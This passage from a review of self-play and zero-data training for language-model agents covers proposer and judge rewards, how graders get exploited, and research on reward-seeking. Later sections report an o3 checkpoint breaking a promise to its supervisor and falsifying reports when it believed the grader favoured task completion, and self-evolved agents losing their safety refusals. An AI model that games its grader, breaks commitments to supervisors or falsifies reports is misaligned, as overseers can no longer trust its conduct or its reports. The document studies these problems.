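If the new data resembles the old, the gain is close to zero. Training stops when the gain stays below 10% of its first value for two rounds in a row.

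In a 15-round run of R-Zero, the gain reached zero in the third round. Accuracy peaked in the fourth and began to fall in the ninth, so the rule would have stopped training close to the peak without using any correct answers. Other common signals, such as the variety of the model's outputs, gave no clear warning. But the rule measures only how unfamiliar the new data is. Random text is also hard to predict, so a proposer that started writing nonsense could keep the gain high.

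## Search and tool-using agents trained from zero data

A code interpreter or search engine can bring information into self-play that the model didn't have, but that alone doesn't ground the reward in correct answers. If the solver sets up a problem wrongly, the interpreter can calculate correctly and still return a wrong answer. A majority vote will reward that answer if most attempts share the mistake.

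### Agent0: rewarding tasks that call for code

*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same loop as R-Zero, with a proposer ("curriculum agent") and a solver ("executor"), but gives the solver a Python interpreter. Its data gate keeps the tasks on which 30% to 80% of the solver's ten attempts agree on an answer.

In each attempt, the solver reasons, writes code, and reads the output or error message, repeating these steps as needed until it gives a final answer. As in R-Zero, the reward depends on whether that answer matches the majority answer across attempts. Every step in an attempt gets equal credit, including any pointless ones. To limit the harm from wrong pseudo-labels, Xia and colleagues make smaller updates for tasks on which few attempts agree.

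The proposer earns

format check × max(0, a·uncertainty + b·tool use − repetition)

where a and b are weights. Uncertainty is R-Zero's reward for splitting the vote. A useless task can satisfy each of the three terms.

| Term | What it measures | A useless task that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | How close the majority answer's share is to half | "How many whole numbers are there between 1 and 10?", if half the attempts answer 8 and half answer 10 |
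| Tool use | The number of interpreter calls, up to four | A series of small sums that the solver could do without code |
| Repetition | Overlap in wording with other tasks in the batch | A familiar problem retold as a new story |

The interpreter can't determine whether the answer is 8 or 10, because a program can count correctly under either reading of the question. An ambiguous question would score well on all three terms if it used new wording and needed several calculations.

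Counting calls also doesn't show that the solver needed the tool. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that run a search because of a superficial feature of the prompt, ignore the result and still answer correctly. Cues associated with search raised the rate of needless searches on math tasks by up to 39.2 percentage points. Cues associated with code had no similar effect, so the finding suggests caution about tool rewards in general but isn't direct evidence against Agent0.

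Agent0 raised an 8B Qwen model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 49.2% to 58.2%. The untrained model scored 53.2% when given a code interpreter, so self-play added 5 points. R-Zero reached 54.7% without an interpreter. With a 4B model, self-play added 8.3 points by the same comparison.

When Xia and colleagues also removed parts of the method, the average fell to 46.8% with an untrained proposer, 48.7% without the tool reward and 47.9% without the repetition penalty. They interpret these drops as evidence that each part is necessary. But all three scores are below the 53.2% that the model reached with the interpreter and no training. R-Zero has no tool reward and still improved the same starting model, so the missing reward can't fully explain the 48.7% score.

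The solver from the first of three rounds averaged 1.65 tool calls on first-round tasks and 2.60 on third-round tasks, while its success rate fell from 64% to 51%. Xia and colleagues conclude that the tasks became harder and more dependent on the tool. But the proposer earned reward for tool calls, so we would expect the count to rise whether or not the calls were useful.

### Tool-R0: choosing tools and filling in their arguments

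In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained agents to call many kinds of tool. The proposer writes a request, such as booking a flight, along with a menu of tools and the correct call. Given the request and the menu, the solver has to pick the right tool and fill in its arguments, such as the city and the date. The tools exist only as descriptions, so a program compares the solver's call with the proposer's without running either.

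The proposer's reward has several parts:

- **Format.** The program must be able to read the menu and the call.
- **Validity.** The proposer earns 0.4 if the tool is on the menu, 0.4 if the call includes all the required arguments, and 0.2 if the values appear in the request.
- **Difficulty.** The proposer earns 1 if two to six of the solver's eight attempts match its call, about 0.58 for one or seven matches, 0.11 for eight, and nothing for none.
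- **Coherence.** The current solver rates how well the call fits the request.

These checks catch calls to unavailable tools, but not calls that are wrong for the request. They also slightly discourage some useful tasks, such as a request for a flight "next Friday", which loses the 0.2 for values if the correct call has to contain the calendar date. Before the solver trains, the system removes near-duplicates and keeps tasks on which the solver's attempts consistently match the proposer's call. This probably removes many wrong calls, but not mistakes that both models make.

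Acikgoz and colleagues compared self-play with training on four curated datasets, using the same 1.5B model. Self-play had the highest reported average across five benchmarks, at 47.84%, compared with 46.06% for the best dataset, ToolRL. The five scores listed for self-play average 47.3%, however, so its lead is closer to 1.2 points than 1.8. The lead is also uneven, with self-play 10 points ahead on SealTool and 11 behind on API-Bank, which tests tool use in conversation. The result supports the claim that self-play can match these datasets for a small model, but not that it is consistently better.

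Larger models gained less from self-play, which added about 23 points to the 1.5B model but only 4.5 to a 3B one. The two ended up with nearly the same score. In a longer run of five rounds, the smaller models usually peaked around the third and then levelled off or got slightly worse, while the 3B model kept improving slowly. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that small models soon reach the limit of their stored knowledge.

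Training the proposer mattered more in Tool-R0 than in Absolute Zero, where it added only 1.4 points. Without it, Tool-R0's average fell by 6.2 points. Using one set of weights for both roles led to a 17.4-point drop, which Acikgoz and colleagues attribute to conflicting updates, because one role has to explore while the other has to be precise. Absolute Zero improved with shared weights, so the conflict probably depends on the task or the training method.

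People still supply a list of domains and decide how often each should appear. For each task, the system gives the proposer a domain and the number of tools and calls, because a proposer given only general instructions tends to repeat a few patterns.

### Dr. Zero: writing questions from Wikipedia

In *Dr. Zero*, Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching English Wikipedia. The proposer writes each question from a passage and a required number of hops, or linked facts. For a three-hop question, it picks a fact in the passage, runs two searches to follow links to other facts, and asks for the last one. The solver is given only the question and earns reward if its answer exactly matches the proposer's answer.

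This reward has a better connection to the outside world than a vote, because the answer is supposed to come from a document. But no separate check confirms that the documents support it. If k of the solver's n attempts match, the proposer earns

(n − k)/(n − 1) if k is between 0 and n, and 0 if k is exactly 0 or n

plus up to 0.5 for format. With five attempts, one match earns 1, two earn 0.75 and four earn 0.25. A hard question with a correct answer can therefore earn the maximum, and so can a question with a wrong answer that one attempt happens to match. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards reduce wrong and ambiguous answers without eliminating them.

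The reward doesn't guarantee a good search question either. *Dr. Free* (2026) points out that a proposer can earn a difficulty reward without searching, by writing a question whose answer is already in the starting passage.

Search-R1, the main comparison, was trained with reinforcement learning on questions and answers that people had prepared. The table averages three single-hop and four multi-hop question benchmarks. The R-Zero agent is a version that Yue and colleagues adapted for search.

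| Agent | Size | Single-hop | Multi-hop | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero with search | 3B | 42.4% | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Search-R1 | 3B | 40.8% | 26.6% | 32.7% |
| Dr. Zero | 3B | 46.7% | 22.0% | 32.6% |
| Search-R1 | 7B | 46.9% | 32.1% | 38.4% |
| Dr. Zero | 7B | 47.7% | 29.3% | 37.2% |

Dr. Zero nearly matched Search-R1 overall because it did better on simple questions and worse on multi-hop questions, which need several searches. R-Zero's weakness on multi-hop questions probably comes from the questions it generated, since 95.6% of a sample of 500 had only one hop. Dr. Zero avoids this because 60% of its prompts ask for two to four hops, a share the researchers set in advance rather than one the proposer learned.

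The 3B agent's average rose from 30.4% after one round to 31.9% and then 32.6%. The 7B agent reached 37.2% in the second round and fell to 36.0% in the third, and the table uses the second-round score. Further rounds brought little or no improvement at either size. The most common cause of failed training was a mismatch in how the software encoded text between turns. This affected the 7B model more often, so the 7B agent's decline may have had little to do with the quality of its tasks.

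Yue and colleagues list preventing "entropy collapse" in larger models as future work. In entropy collapse, a model's choices become so predictable that its attempts at a task are nearly identical, which leaves GRPO little to compare. Their paper includes no experiment that demonstrates this collapse. The 3B solver's entropy fell quickly and settled at a low level, but its scores were still rising, and the researchers interpret the drop as growing confidence.

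"Zero data" here means no prepared questions or answers, but the proposer still depends on text that people wrote. Without a starting passage, the 3B agent's first-round average fell from 30.4% to 24.5%, the largest drop from any change the researchers tested.

### SearchMaster: questions that need only one search

A question about which river runs through the town where a novelist was born appears to need one search for the town and another for the river, but the novelist's own page may mention both. *SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls such questions "pseudo multi-hop".

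A 9B Qwen model wrote 10,000 search tasks, and another model, GLM-5, classified them. Only 24.2% required combining several documents. Another 47.1% were pseudo multi-hop, meaning they only appeared to require this, and 28.7% were invalid because they gave away the answer or lacked support in the documents. These flaws were present before any self-play.

Tan and colleagues first rewarded the proposer most when half the solver's attempts succeeded. They then measured each task's search depth, the smallest number of different searches in any successful attempt. Within 20 rounds of training, depth rose and then settled at about two or three searches. The proposer was still finding tasks of the right difficulty, but these tasks no longer gave the solver much practice at tasks that needed many searches.

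To prevent it, Tan and colleagues require the proposer to build a chain of linked facts before it writes the question, and they change its reward to

0.2 + 0.8·min(depth/10, 1)

for tasks that some but not all attempts solve. If the successful attempts used two, seven and nine searches, the depth is two and the reward is 0.36, because one attempt found a shortcut. With this reward, depth stayed at eight to ten searches. After training with the full method, 78.6% of the proposer's tasks were truly multi-hop.

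The agents also started opening documents too often. In late attempts where the agent opened at least twice as many documents as it ran searches, 56.3% of the extra openings were of documents it had already seen. Opening documents had helped early in training, so the reward had reinforced the habit. Tan and colleagues added a penalty that starts at 1.5 openings per search and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at 2.5, so a correct answer with two openings per search earns 0.75 instead of 1.

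The table shows the 9B agent's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 difficult search questions whose documents come from a different source than the training documents.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.1% |
| Self-play with the success-rate reward | 45.2% |
| With fact chains | 53.3% |
| With fact chains and the depth reward | 57.7% |
| With the penalty for opening documents as well | 60.2% |

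Even the flawed curriculum produced half of the total gain. Drift wasted some of the training but did not make the agent worse than when it started.

A weakness of the depth reward is that every task looks deeper if the solver habitually repeats searches in slightly different words. Nothing in the solver's reward discourages this, and extra searches even reduce the penalty for opening documents. The benchmark gains suggest that much of the extra searching was useful, but the depth measurements alone don't show this.

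Tan and colleagues use one model to propose tasks and solve them, as Absolute Zero does. A fixed copy of the starting model checks the tasks and grades the answers.

### AnchorLoop: last round's solver as a reference

Agent0's progress slows quickly. In *Self-Evolve With a Reference*, Liao, Zhao and Cao (2026) ran it on a 4B Qwen model, and the model's average mathematics score rose by 5.8 points in the first round, 2.0 in the second and 0.9 in the third. Their method, AnchorLoop, freezes a copy of the solver at the end of each round and uses this copy, the anchor, in training both the solver and the proposer in the next round.

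In solver training, the anchor makes eight attempts at each task, and their most common answer becomes a second pseudo-label. Each of the current solver's attempts then gets two scores: c is 1 if it matches the current majority, and h is 1 if it matches the anchor's majority. The advantage becomes

0.4 × (c, normalised within the group) + 0.6 × (c − h, normalised within the group)

Suppose four of the solver's eight attempts answer A, two answer B and two answer C, while the anchor's majority answer is B. Ordinary GRPO gives the attempts that answered A an advantage of +1 and all the others −1. With the anchor, A gets +0.94, B gets −1.30 and C gets −0.58. Despite its name, the anchor pushes the solver away from its earlier answers, which helps if the new majority answer is right and does extra harm if the old one was right.

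The anchor can change how attempts rank against one another only if their answers differ. If all eight attempts answer A, they all have c = 1 and the same h, whether the anchor answers A or B, so subtracting the group average leaves zero in both terms.

The second term is also zero when the two majorities are the same, which was common. In the first round, the term was zero in 63% to 75% of the 4B model's groups, depending on the stage of training. In those groups, if the current attempts still differed, only the first term remained, at 40% of its usual size. AnchorLoop therefore weakens many ordinary updates and adds information to others. Liao and colleagues compared four versions under matched settings, but none of them separates these two effects.

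In proposer training, the anchor provides an extra reward for a task:

0.4 × max(0, solver's agreement rate − anchor's agreement rate)

The proposer trains before the solver in each round, so the solver and the anchor are still identical, and any difference between their agreement rates is due to chance. The average bonus is largest for tasks on which agreement varies most between samples, roughly the tasks that the uncertainty reward already favours. If about half the attempts agree, the bonus averages only about 0.04, while the uncertainty reward can reach 1.

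AnchorLoop's other weights allow useless tasks. Four tool calls per attempt earn a reward of 1, as much as an evenly split vote. The system also drops Agent0's agreement filter and accepts every task in the right format. A task could therefore earn a high reward and enter training even if all attempts agree after four unnecessary calculations, and the solver would learn nothing from it.

The table gives averages over five training runs, each with three rounds.

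| Training | 4B Qwen, mathematics | 4B Qwen, general | 7B MiMo, mathematics | 7B MiMo, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent0 | 52.7% | 45.1% | 61.0% | 40.1% |
| AnchorLoop | 55.2% | 47.9% | 63.5% | 42.8% |

The gains of 2.5 points in mathematics and up to 2.8 in general reasoning are several times the typical variation between runs, which was about half a point. But AnchorLoop took 17.6% longer per round, and Liao and colleagues didn't compare the methods with equal computing time. On the 4B model, letting only the solver use the anchor added 1.7 points in mathematics, and letting only the proposer use it added 0.9.

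Replacing the anchor after every round also helped. After four rounds, AnchorLoop scored 56.3% in mathematics, compared with 53.3% when the anchor was always the original base model. No model saved in the first five rounds scored higher than 56.3%, so AnchorLoop may have delayed the plateau without removing it.

Liao and colleagues state that the reference measures agreement, not correctness. In one of their examples, the task was to count the ways to seat five people at a round table, treating rotations as the same arrangement. The answer is 24, but most attempts by both the solver and the anchor gave 120, the number of ways to seat them in a row. Because the majorities matched, the anchor gave no sign of a mistake, and the vote rewarded the attempts that answered 120.

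Such mistakes can also affect later tasks, because the solver's agreement rate helps determine the proposer's reward. *False Frontiers* (2026) studies this feedback in search agents and calls it "co-cheating". The paper borrows from statistics the principle of keeping the data a model learns from separate from the data it evaluates. This could stop a solver from confirming mistakes it picked up during self-play, but it would not help with the round table, because both solvers inherited that mistake from the base model.

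## Graders trained together with the agent

A majority vote needs short answers that a program can compare. If a user asks for a report on the debate about replacing office workers with AI, eight attempts produce eight different reports, and no single report is the correct one. Developers usually use a model as a judge to score this kind of work, and the judge usually stays fixed while the agent improves.

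An agent trained against a fixed judge can learn to trigger the judge's mistakes, as the models in the arithmetic experiments did. It can also improve until the judge can no longer tell good attempts from better ones. GRPO makes this second problem worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a meaningless difference in scores can count as much as a real one. If half the attempts score 0.951 and half score 0.949, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the scores had been 0.9 and 0.1.

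Training the judge along with the agent might help with both problems, but the judge then needs something to learn from.

### Self-rewarding models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), one model both writes the answers and judges them, so training changes the judge too. As Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *J-Zero*, the model scores its own answers to prompts from an outside seed set, then trains to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

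Chu and colleagues warn that this can reinforce the judge's biases. For example, if the model scores answers higher for being longer, training on its own labels teaches it to write longer answers, and nothing in the loop corrects the bias.

### J-Zero: labels from how an answer was made

J-Zero, released in August 2026, has three models. The Challenger writes tasks, the Solver answers them, and the Judge gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. For a task in the right format, the Challenger earns

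max(0, 1 − Solver's average score − repetition penalty)

The system then keeps the tasks on which the Judge's scores vary most and trains the Solver on them with GRPO, using those scores as rewards.

After that, the Judge trains on pairs of answers to other tasks by minimising

L = −log σ( J(better answer) − J(worse answer) )

where J is the Judge's raw score and σ converts the difference into a probability. The loss falls as the Judge scores the better answer further above the worse one. What matters is how the system decides which answer is better. It never consults the Judge's scores, and relies instead on how each answer was made.

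In half of the pairs, the Solver and the Challenger answer the same task, and the Solver's answer counts as better because only the Solver has practised answering. In the other half, the Challenger splits a task into three to five subtasks. For a family's week in Paris, these might be transport, hotels, activities and restaurants. The Solver answers each subtask, and the Challenger combines the results into one answer, which counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

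The second kind of pair is meant to keep the Judge's standard above the Solver's level, since it includes answers better than the Solver can currently write in one attempt. The standard still changes as the Solver improves, and nothing outside the three models keeps it constant.

Many of the labels were wrong at first. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. In the first iteration, its choices matched 87.9% of the labels that favoured the Solver over the Challenger, but only 21.1% of those that favoured the combined answer. Overall, only about 55% of the labels were right by this measure, close to the 50% expected by chance. The combined answers won most comparisons from the fourth iteration on, and later 70% to 80% of them, while the Solver's win rate over the Challenger fell to about 66% as the tasks became hard for both. The Judge trained on only 512 pairs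 per iteration, which may be why the early mistakes did little harm.

### How much did training the judge add?

The table shows average scores for a 4B Qwen model on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

| Training | Checkable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero with only Solver-Challenger pairs | 53.2 | 18.7 |
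| J-Zero with only subtask pairs | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Most of the improvement came without training the judge. Training the agent with a fixed judge produced 7.8 of the 9.5 points gained on checkable tasks and 6.8 of the 11.2 gained on open-ended ones. That judge, Skywork-Reward-V2, is an existing reward model built on preference data that people and AI curated together. J-Zero is still supervision-free, but it starts with a good deal of human judgment that R-Zero lacks.

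For three iterations, the Solver improved about as much with a fixed judge as with a trained one. It then levelled off with the fixed judge, but was still improving at the tenth iteration with the trained one. Chu and colleagues conclude that the Solver had reached the limit of what the fixed judge could distinguish. However, a fixed 3B judge led to a higher open-ended score (19.6) than a fixed 8B judge from the same family (16.4), which fits this explanation poorly because we would expect the smaller judge to have the lower limit. Training the judge improved the results at both sizes, but each version has only one score, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The gains were much smaller for a 3B Llama model, at 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

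In the final evaluation, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, which had no part in training, graded the open-ended tasks, and programs did much of the checking on other tasks. The two models could still share the Judge's stylistic preferences. In the hardest pairs of a separate test of reward models, the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one. The Judge's accuracy on these pairs rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, which is some evidence that it had not simply learned to prefer polished prose.

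Chu and colleagues ended each J-Zero training run when its average benchmark score began to fall, so the decision to stop still depended on tests outside the training loop.

### G-Zero: hints instead of a judge

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), released in May 2026 by a team that includes R-Zero's lead author, does without a judge. A proposer writes a request and a hint. The request might be for a resignation email, with a hint to open with thanks for specific experiences and keep the reason for leaving brief. The model first answers without the hint. The system then measures how much less likely that answer becomes once the model sees the hint:

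δ = average over tokens of [ log π(token | request) − log π(token | request, hint) ]

If the hint halves the probability of every token, δ is log 2, or 0.69. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated requests. The model then answers again with the hint, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer this answer to its first one. DPO learns from pairs of answers without a reward model.

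δ measures how much a hint changes the answer, not whether it improves it, so a misleading hint can also score well. Huang and colleagues prove that their method can approach the best available policy, but the proof assumes that most hinted answers really are better.

After two rounds, the average over seven scores rose from 34.0% to 35.4% for an 8B Qwen model and from 42.8% to 43.9% for an 8B Llama model. On the chat benchmark, the Llama model gained 3.7 points and the Qwen model lost 0.5. The chat answers were graded by Qwen3-235B, which had no role in training but belongs to the same family as the trained Qwen model. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, G-Zero peaked after two iterations. Training without a judge removes one thing the model could exploit, but here it also seems to have left a weak training signal.

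### One model that writes and grades research reports

In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (June 2026), Zhu, Cai and colleagues trained search agents to write long reports. In their method, SCORE, one set of weights acts as both evaluator and solver. The evaluator chooses criteria, such as completeness or use of citations, and gives each a weight. The solver writes eight reports on a question. The evaluator then searches for evidence and scores them, and each report earns

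validity × (1 + Σ weight × score)

The evaluator's own reward is the average similarity between the reports' conclusions, which a program calculates from the distinctive words they share. The evaluator therefore gets the highest reward for criteria that lead the solver to the same conclusion every time, whether or not it is true. Zhu and colleagues describe this reward as a measure of stability, not correctness.

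GPT-5.2 adjusts the evaluator's rules every five updates. It can require certain criteria, limit their weights and set a minimum number of searches. These controls weren't always enough. When the researchers froze the solver and trained only the evaluator, the evaluator learned to choose superficial criteria that produced consistent reports, and the share of valid citations fell sharply.

With more training data, the solver instead learned to exploit the evaluator's blind spots. The reward rose and then fell, and the reports became less accurate. The Qwen model trained on only 255 questions, and Zhu and colleagues say stable training needs strict early stopping. Majority voting was also more stable on small sets of problems. Training the grader alongside the agent doesn't rule out exploitation.

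SCORE raised overall report quality by 2.5 to 5.0 points across two models and two agent designs, but ordinary DPO training came within 0.6 points of SCORE in three of the four cases. SCORE's advantage was clearer on citations. For the Qwen model in one agent design, it raised the share of valid citations from 36% to 66%, compared with 31% after DPO. GPT-5.2 graded the final reports. It was only partly independent, because it had set the rules for the separate evaluator that gave the rewards.

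### The Red Queen Gödel Machine: a fixed test for evaluators

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, first released in June 2026) has a model repeatedly edit the code and prompts of agents and their evaluators, without changing the model's weights. A search keeps the most promising versions. One evaluator stays fixed for a period called an epoch. At the end, rival evaluators compete on a set of labelled examples that never changes, called the anchor. The anchor for paper reviewers is a set of papers with known accept or reject decisions, and the anchor for proof graders is a set of mathematical proofs that people have graded.

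To compare evaluators, the system uses a cautious estimate of accuracy:

5th percentile of Beta(1 + number right, 1 + number wrong)

An evaluator that is right on 8 of 10 examples scores 0.53, while one that is right on 80 of 100 scores about 0.73, so an evaluator is unlikely to take over because of a few lucky answers. When a new evaluator does take over, the system erases the scores that depended on the old one. Human labels determine which reviewer or grader takes over, so the runs on papers and proofs still depend on human supervision.

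The anchor stops an evaluator from adopting its agents' standards, but only for the kind of work the anchor contains. The anchor for the paper reviewer contains human-written papers, but the reviewer has to judge AI-written ones. One reviewer from a baseline search accepted AI papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human papers. Iacob and colleagues therefore also rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The reviewer that won under this rule accepted about 30% of both human and AI papers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for an earlier reviewer. No human reviewer read the AI papers, so the similar acceptance rates don't show that it judged them accurately.

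A better score on the anchor didn't always make an evaluator useful during the search either. In a run on the software benchmark DeepSWE, every code reviewer except the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed their tests. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but also only 35% of passing ones. The search had produced its best coding agent before this reviewer took over, so the reviewer can't have helped produce it.

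The benchmark's own tests, which are independent of the reviewers, graded the final coding agents. The best agent passed 23 of 28 separate tasks (82.1%) and the baseline passed 21 (75.0%), a difference of only two tasks. A panel of four AI reviewers, one of them from the same run as the writer, graded the papers. The panel accepted 38.8% of the new writer's papers and 21.8% of the baseline's, with similar resources used for search. Without the run's own reviewer, the figures are 42.0% and 25.7%, so the advantage doesn't depend on that reviewer.

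### Can an agent and its grader drift together?

The argument for training the grader is that an agent can exploit a fixed grader's flaws for the whole run, while a grader that learns from the agent's latest work has a chance to correct them. Iacob and colleagues' experiments give this some support. With a fixed reviewer as the grader, all 75 of the writer's validation papers were eventually accepted, although the reviewer was right on only 78% of the labelled papers. When the system could replace the reviewer, reviewer accuracy rose to 95%, but 90% of the writer's papers were still accepted.

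Yang and colleagues warn that agents, task generators and evaluators may adapt to one another while performance on independent measures stagnates or falls. This could happen in J-Zero because its loss trains the Judge only on the difference between two answers, so the Judge learns nothing from a mistake that both contain. For example, if the Solver has wrongly learned that Python rounds 54.5 to 55, its single answer and its combined answer will probably both include that mistake. If the combined answer justifies the wrong result at greater length, the Judge may learn to score the longer justification higher. The Solver's reward would then rise and the Judge's loss would fall, and no measurement inside the training loop would reveal the mistake.

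The proof-writing results from the Red Queen Gödel Machine may contain an example. Three AI graders scored each prover's work on 20 problems, using a scale from 0 to 7, and one of the graders came from the same run as the new prover.

| Prover | Grader from the new prover's run | Average of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| New prover | 4.95 | 4.03 |
| Baseline prover | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| IMO25, designed by people | 4.05 | 4.08 |

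The grader trained with the new prover gave it almost one point more than the other graders did, but gave IMO25 about the same score as they did. The new prover beats IMO25 by 0.26 points when all three graders are included, but falls slightly behind when its own grader is excluded.

This could be drift, but it could also be chance, since each average covers only 20 problems. The run's grader agreed with human grades more often than the other graders did on a separate set of proofs, so it may have recognised good arguments that they missed. Human grades for the new prover's proofs would help settle the question, but all the graders on the panel were models.

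## What agents learn about their grader

An agent can complete its task as intended and still learn something its developers didn't want. Suppose a coding agent sees a way to cheat on its tests but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. The agent writes good code and earns its reward, but it might cheat the next time it thinks no one is checking.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses a similar case to distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. The agent in the example seeks reward without hacking it. By contrast, a game-playing program that spins its boat in circles to collect points exploits the reward but has no concept of a grader. The experiments with planted errors measured whether models exploited a faulty checker, not whether they had learned to reason about it.

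### Teaching a model what its grader wants

If a grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, a model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that tries to follow their intent. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably show which kind it is. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one.

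In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about their grader and measured how their behaviour changed. They fine-tuned each model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and blog posts. One copy of the model trained on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. A second copy trained on documents with these preferences reversed.

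The documents describe what each party wants but not how AI models respond, so the model has no example to imitate. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be easier, but a capable model might not believe them or might realise it is being tested.

For a feature f, such as the compact lists, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, other party doesn't) − R(other party wants f, grader doesn't)

where R is the share of attempts that contain f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues first convert each share to log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), because a share already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

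The second party is there because early trials without one failed. In one trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents only that EU law favored compact lists. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and began writing compact lists.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one the grader and one the leadership. The gaps identified the right party in nearly every comparison, except that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this mainly to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. A small gap between users and the grader is therefore hard to interpret, but a large change during training is better evidence.

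### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints (saved copies) of o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025. The checkpoints came from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the released model. The run used ordinary reinforcement learning with automated graders, not a self-play loop.

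Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's average preference for the grader over each of users, the leadership and EU law grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. Its preferences among those three changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that the model had simply become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on a set of real-world programming exercises that the model worked through as an agent.

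The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs and the leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

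| Checkpoint | Grader wants completion | Grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at a rate close to 87% before it trained on any documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to lie. It became much more honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. The gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one in a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

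In one attempt, which the researchers selected as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run only the unit tests, and broke its promise.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3 and found no effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automated checks. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does suggest that automated rewards don't always make a model seek reward.

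### Why varied tasks might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because nearly every training environment has a grader.

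*Physics of RL*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the idea with a simpler model. Each attempt is either reward-seeking, with probability p, or relies on local skill, meaning habits that work in one environment but may not help in others. If S is the average reward for reward-seeking attempts and L is the average for the rest, then

average reward = p·S + (1 − p)·L

Training that increases this average by gradient ascent raises the log-odds of reward-seeking at a rate proportional to

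p(1 − p)(S − L)

Reward-seeking therefore becomes more common only while it earns more than local skill does. If p starts very small, reward-seeking spreads slowly. Meanwhile, nearly all the practice improves local skill, so L may catch up with S before reward-seeking becomes common.

Training in more environments can favor reward-seeking over local skills, which don't carry over from one environment to another. Suppose a fixed amount of training is split evenly across 100 environments. Local skills then improve at 1% of the speed they would with a single environment. If an update that strengthens reward-seeking in one environment carries over to each of the others at half strength, reward-seeking grows at (1 + 99 × 0.5)/100, or about half, of its single-environment speed.

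In the post's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to win out, but enough variety could make up for a very low starting rate. This depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking has an initial advantage and transfers at least as well as local skills. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the strict division of attempts into two kinds.

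In a further objection, one reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well without being reward-seeking, so variety should favour useful general skills too. The same reader suggested that reward-seeking might not spread if it depends on local skill in every environment. According to the post, reward-seeking would probably be more likely to win in a related case, where reward-seeking attempts also benefit as local skill improves.

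The o3 study doesn't test the prediction about variety, because its checkpoints differ in how long they were trained, not in how varied their tasks were. Developers want a self-play proposer to write varied tasks, but if the prediction is right, a wide range of tasks with the same kind of grader could also favour reward-seeking.

### Safety losses in agents that train themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that self-training can weaken a model's safety. It tested models before and after training with three systems that generate their own tasks or curriculum, including Absolute Zero, the self-play system for coding problems. All four Absolute Zero models became less safe on two standard tests of how models respond to harmful requests. In separate runs with two 7B models, safety tended to decline over 200 updates.

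A model trained with AgentGen, which generates environments and planning tasks, also became less safe. So did SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and chooses its training tasks based on its recent failures. After training, SEAgent carried out the kinds of harmful instructions it had refused before and no longer avoided phishing websites.

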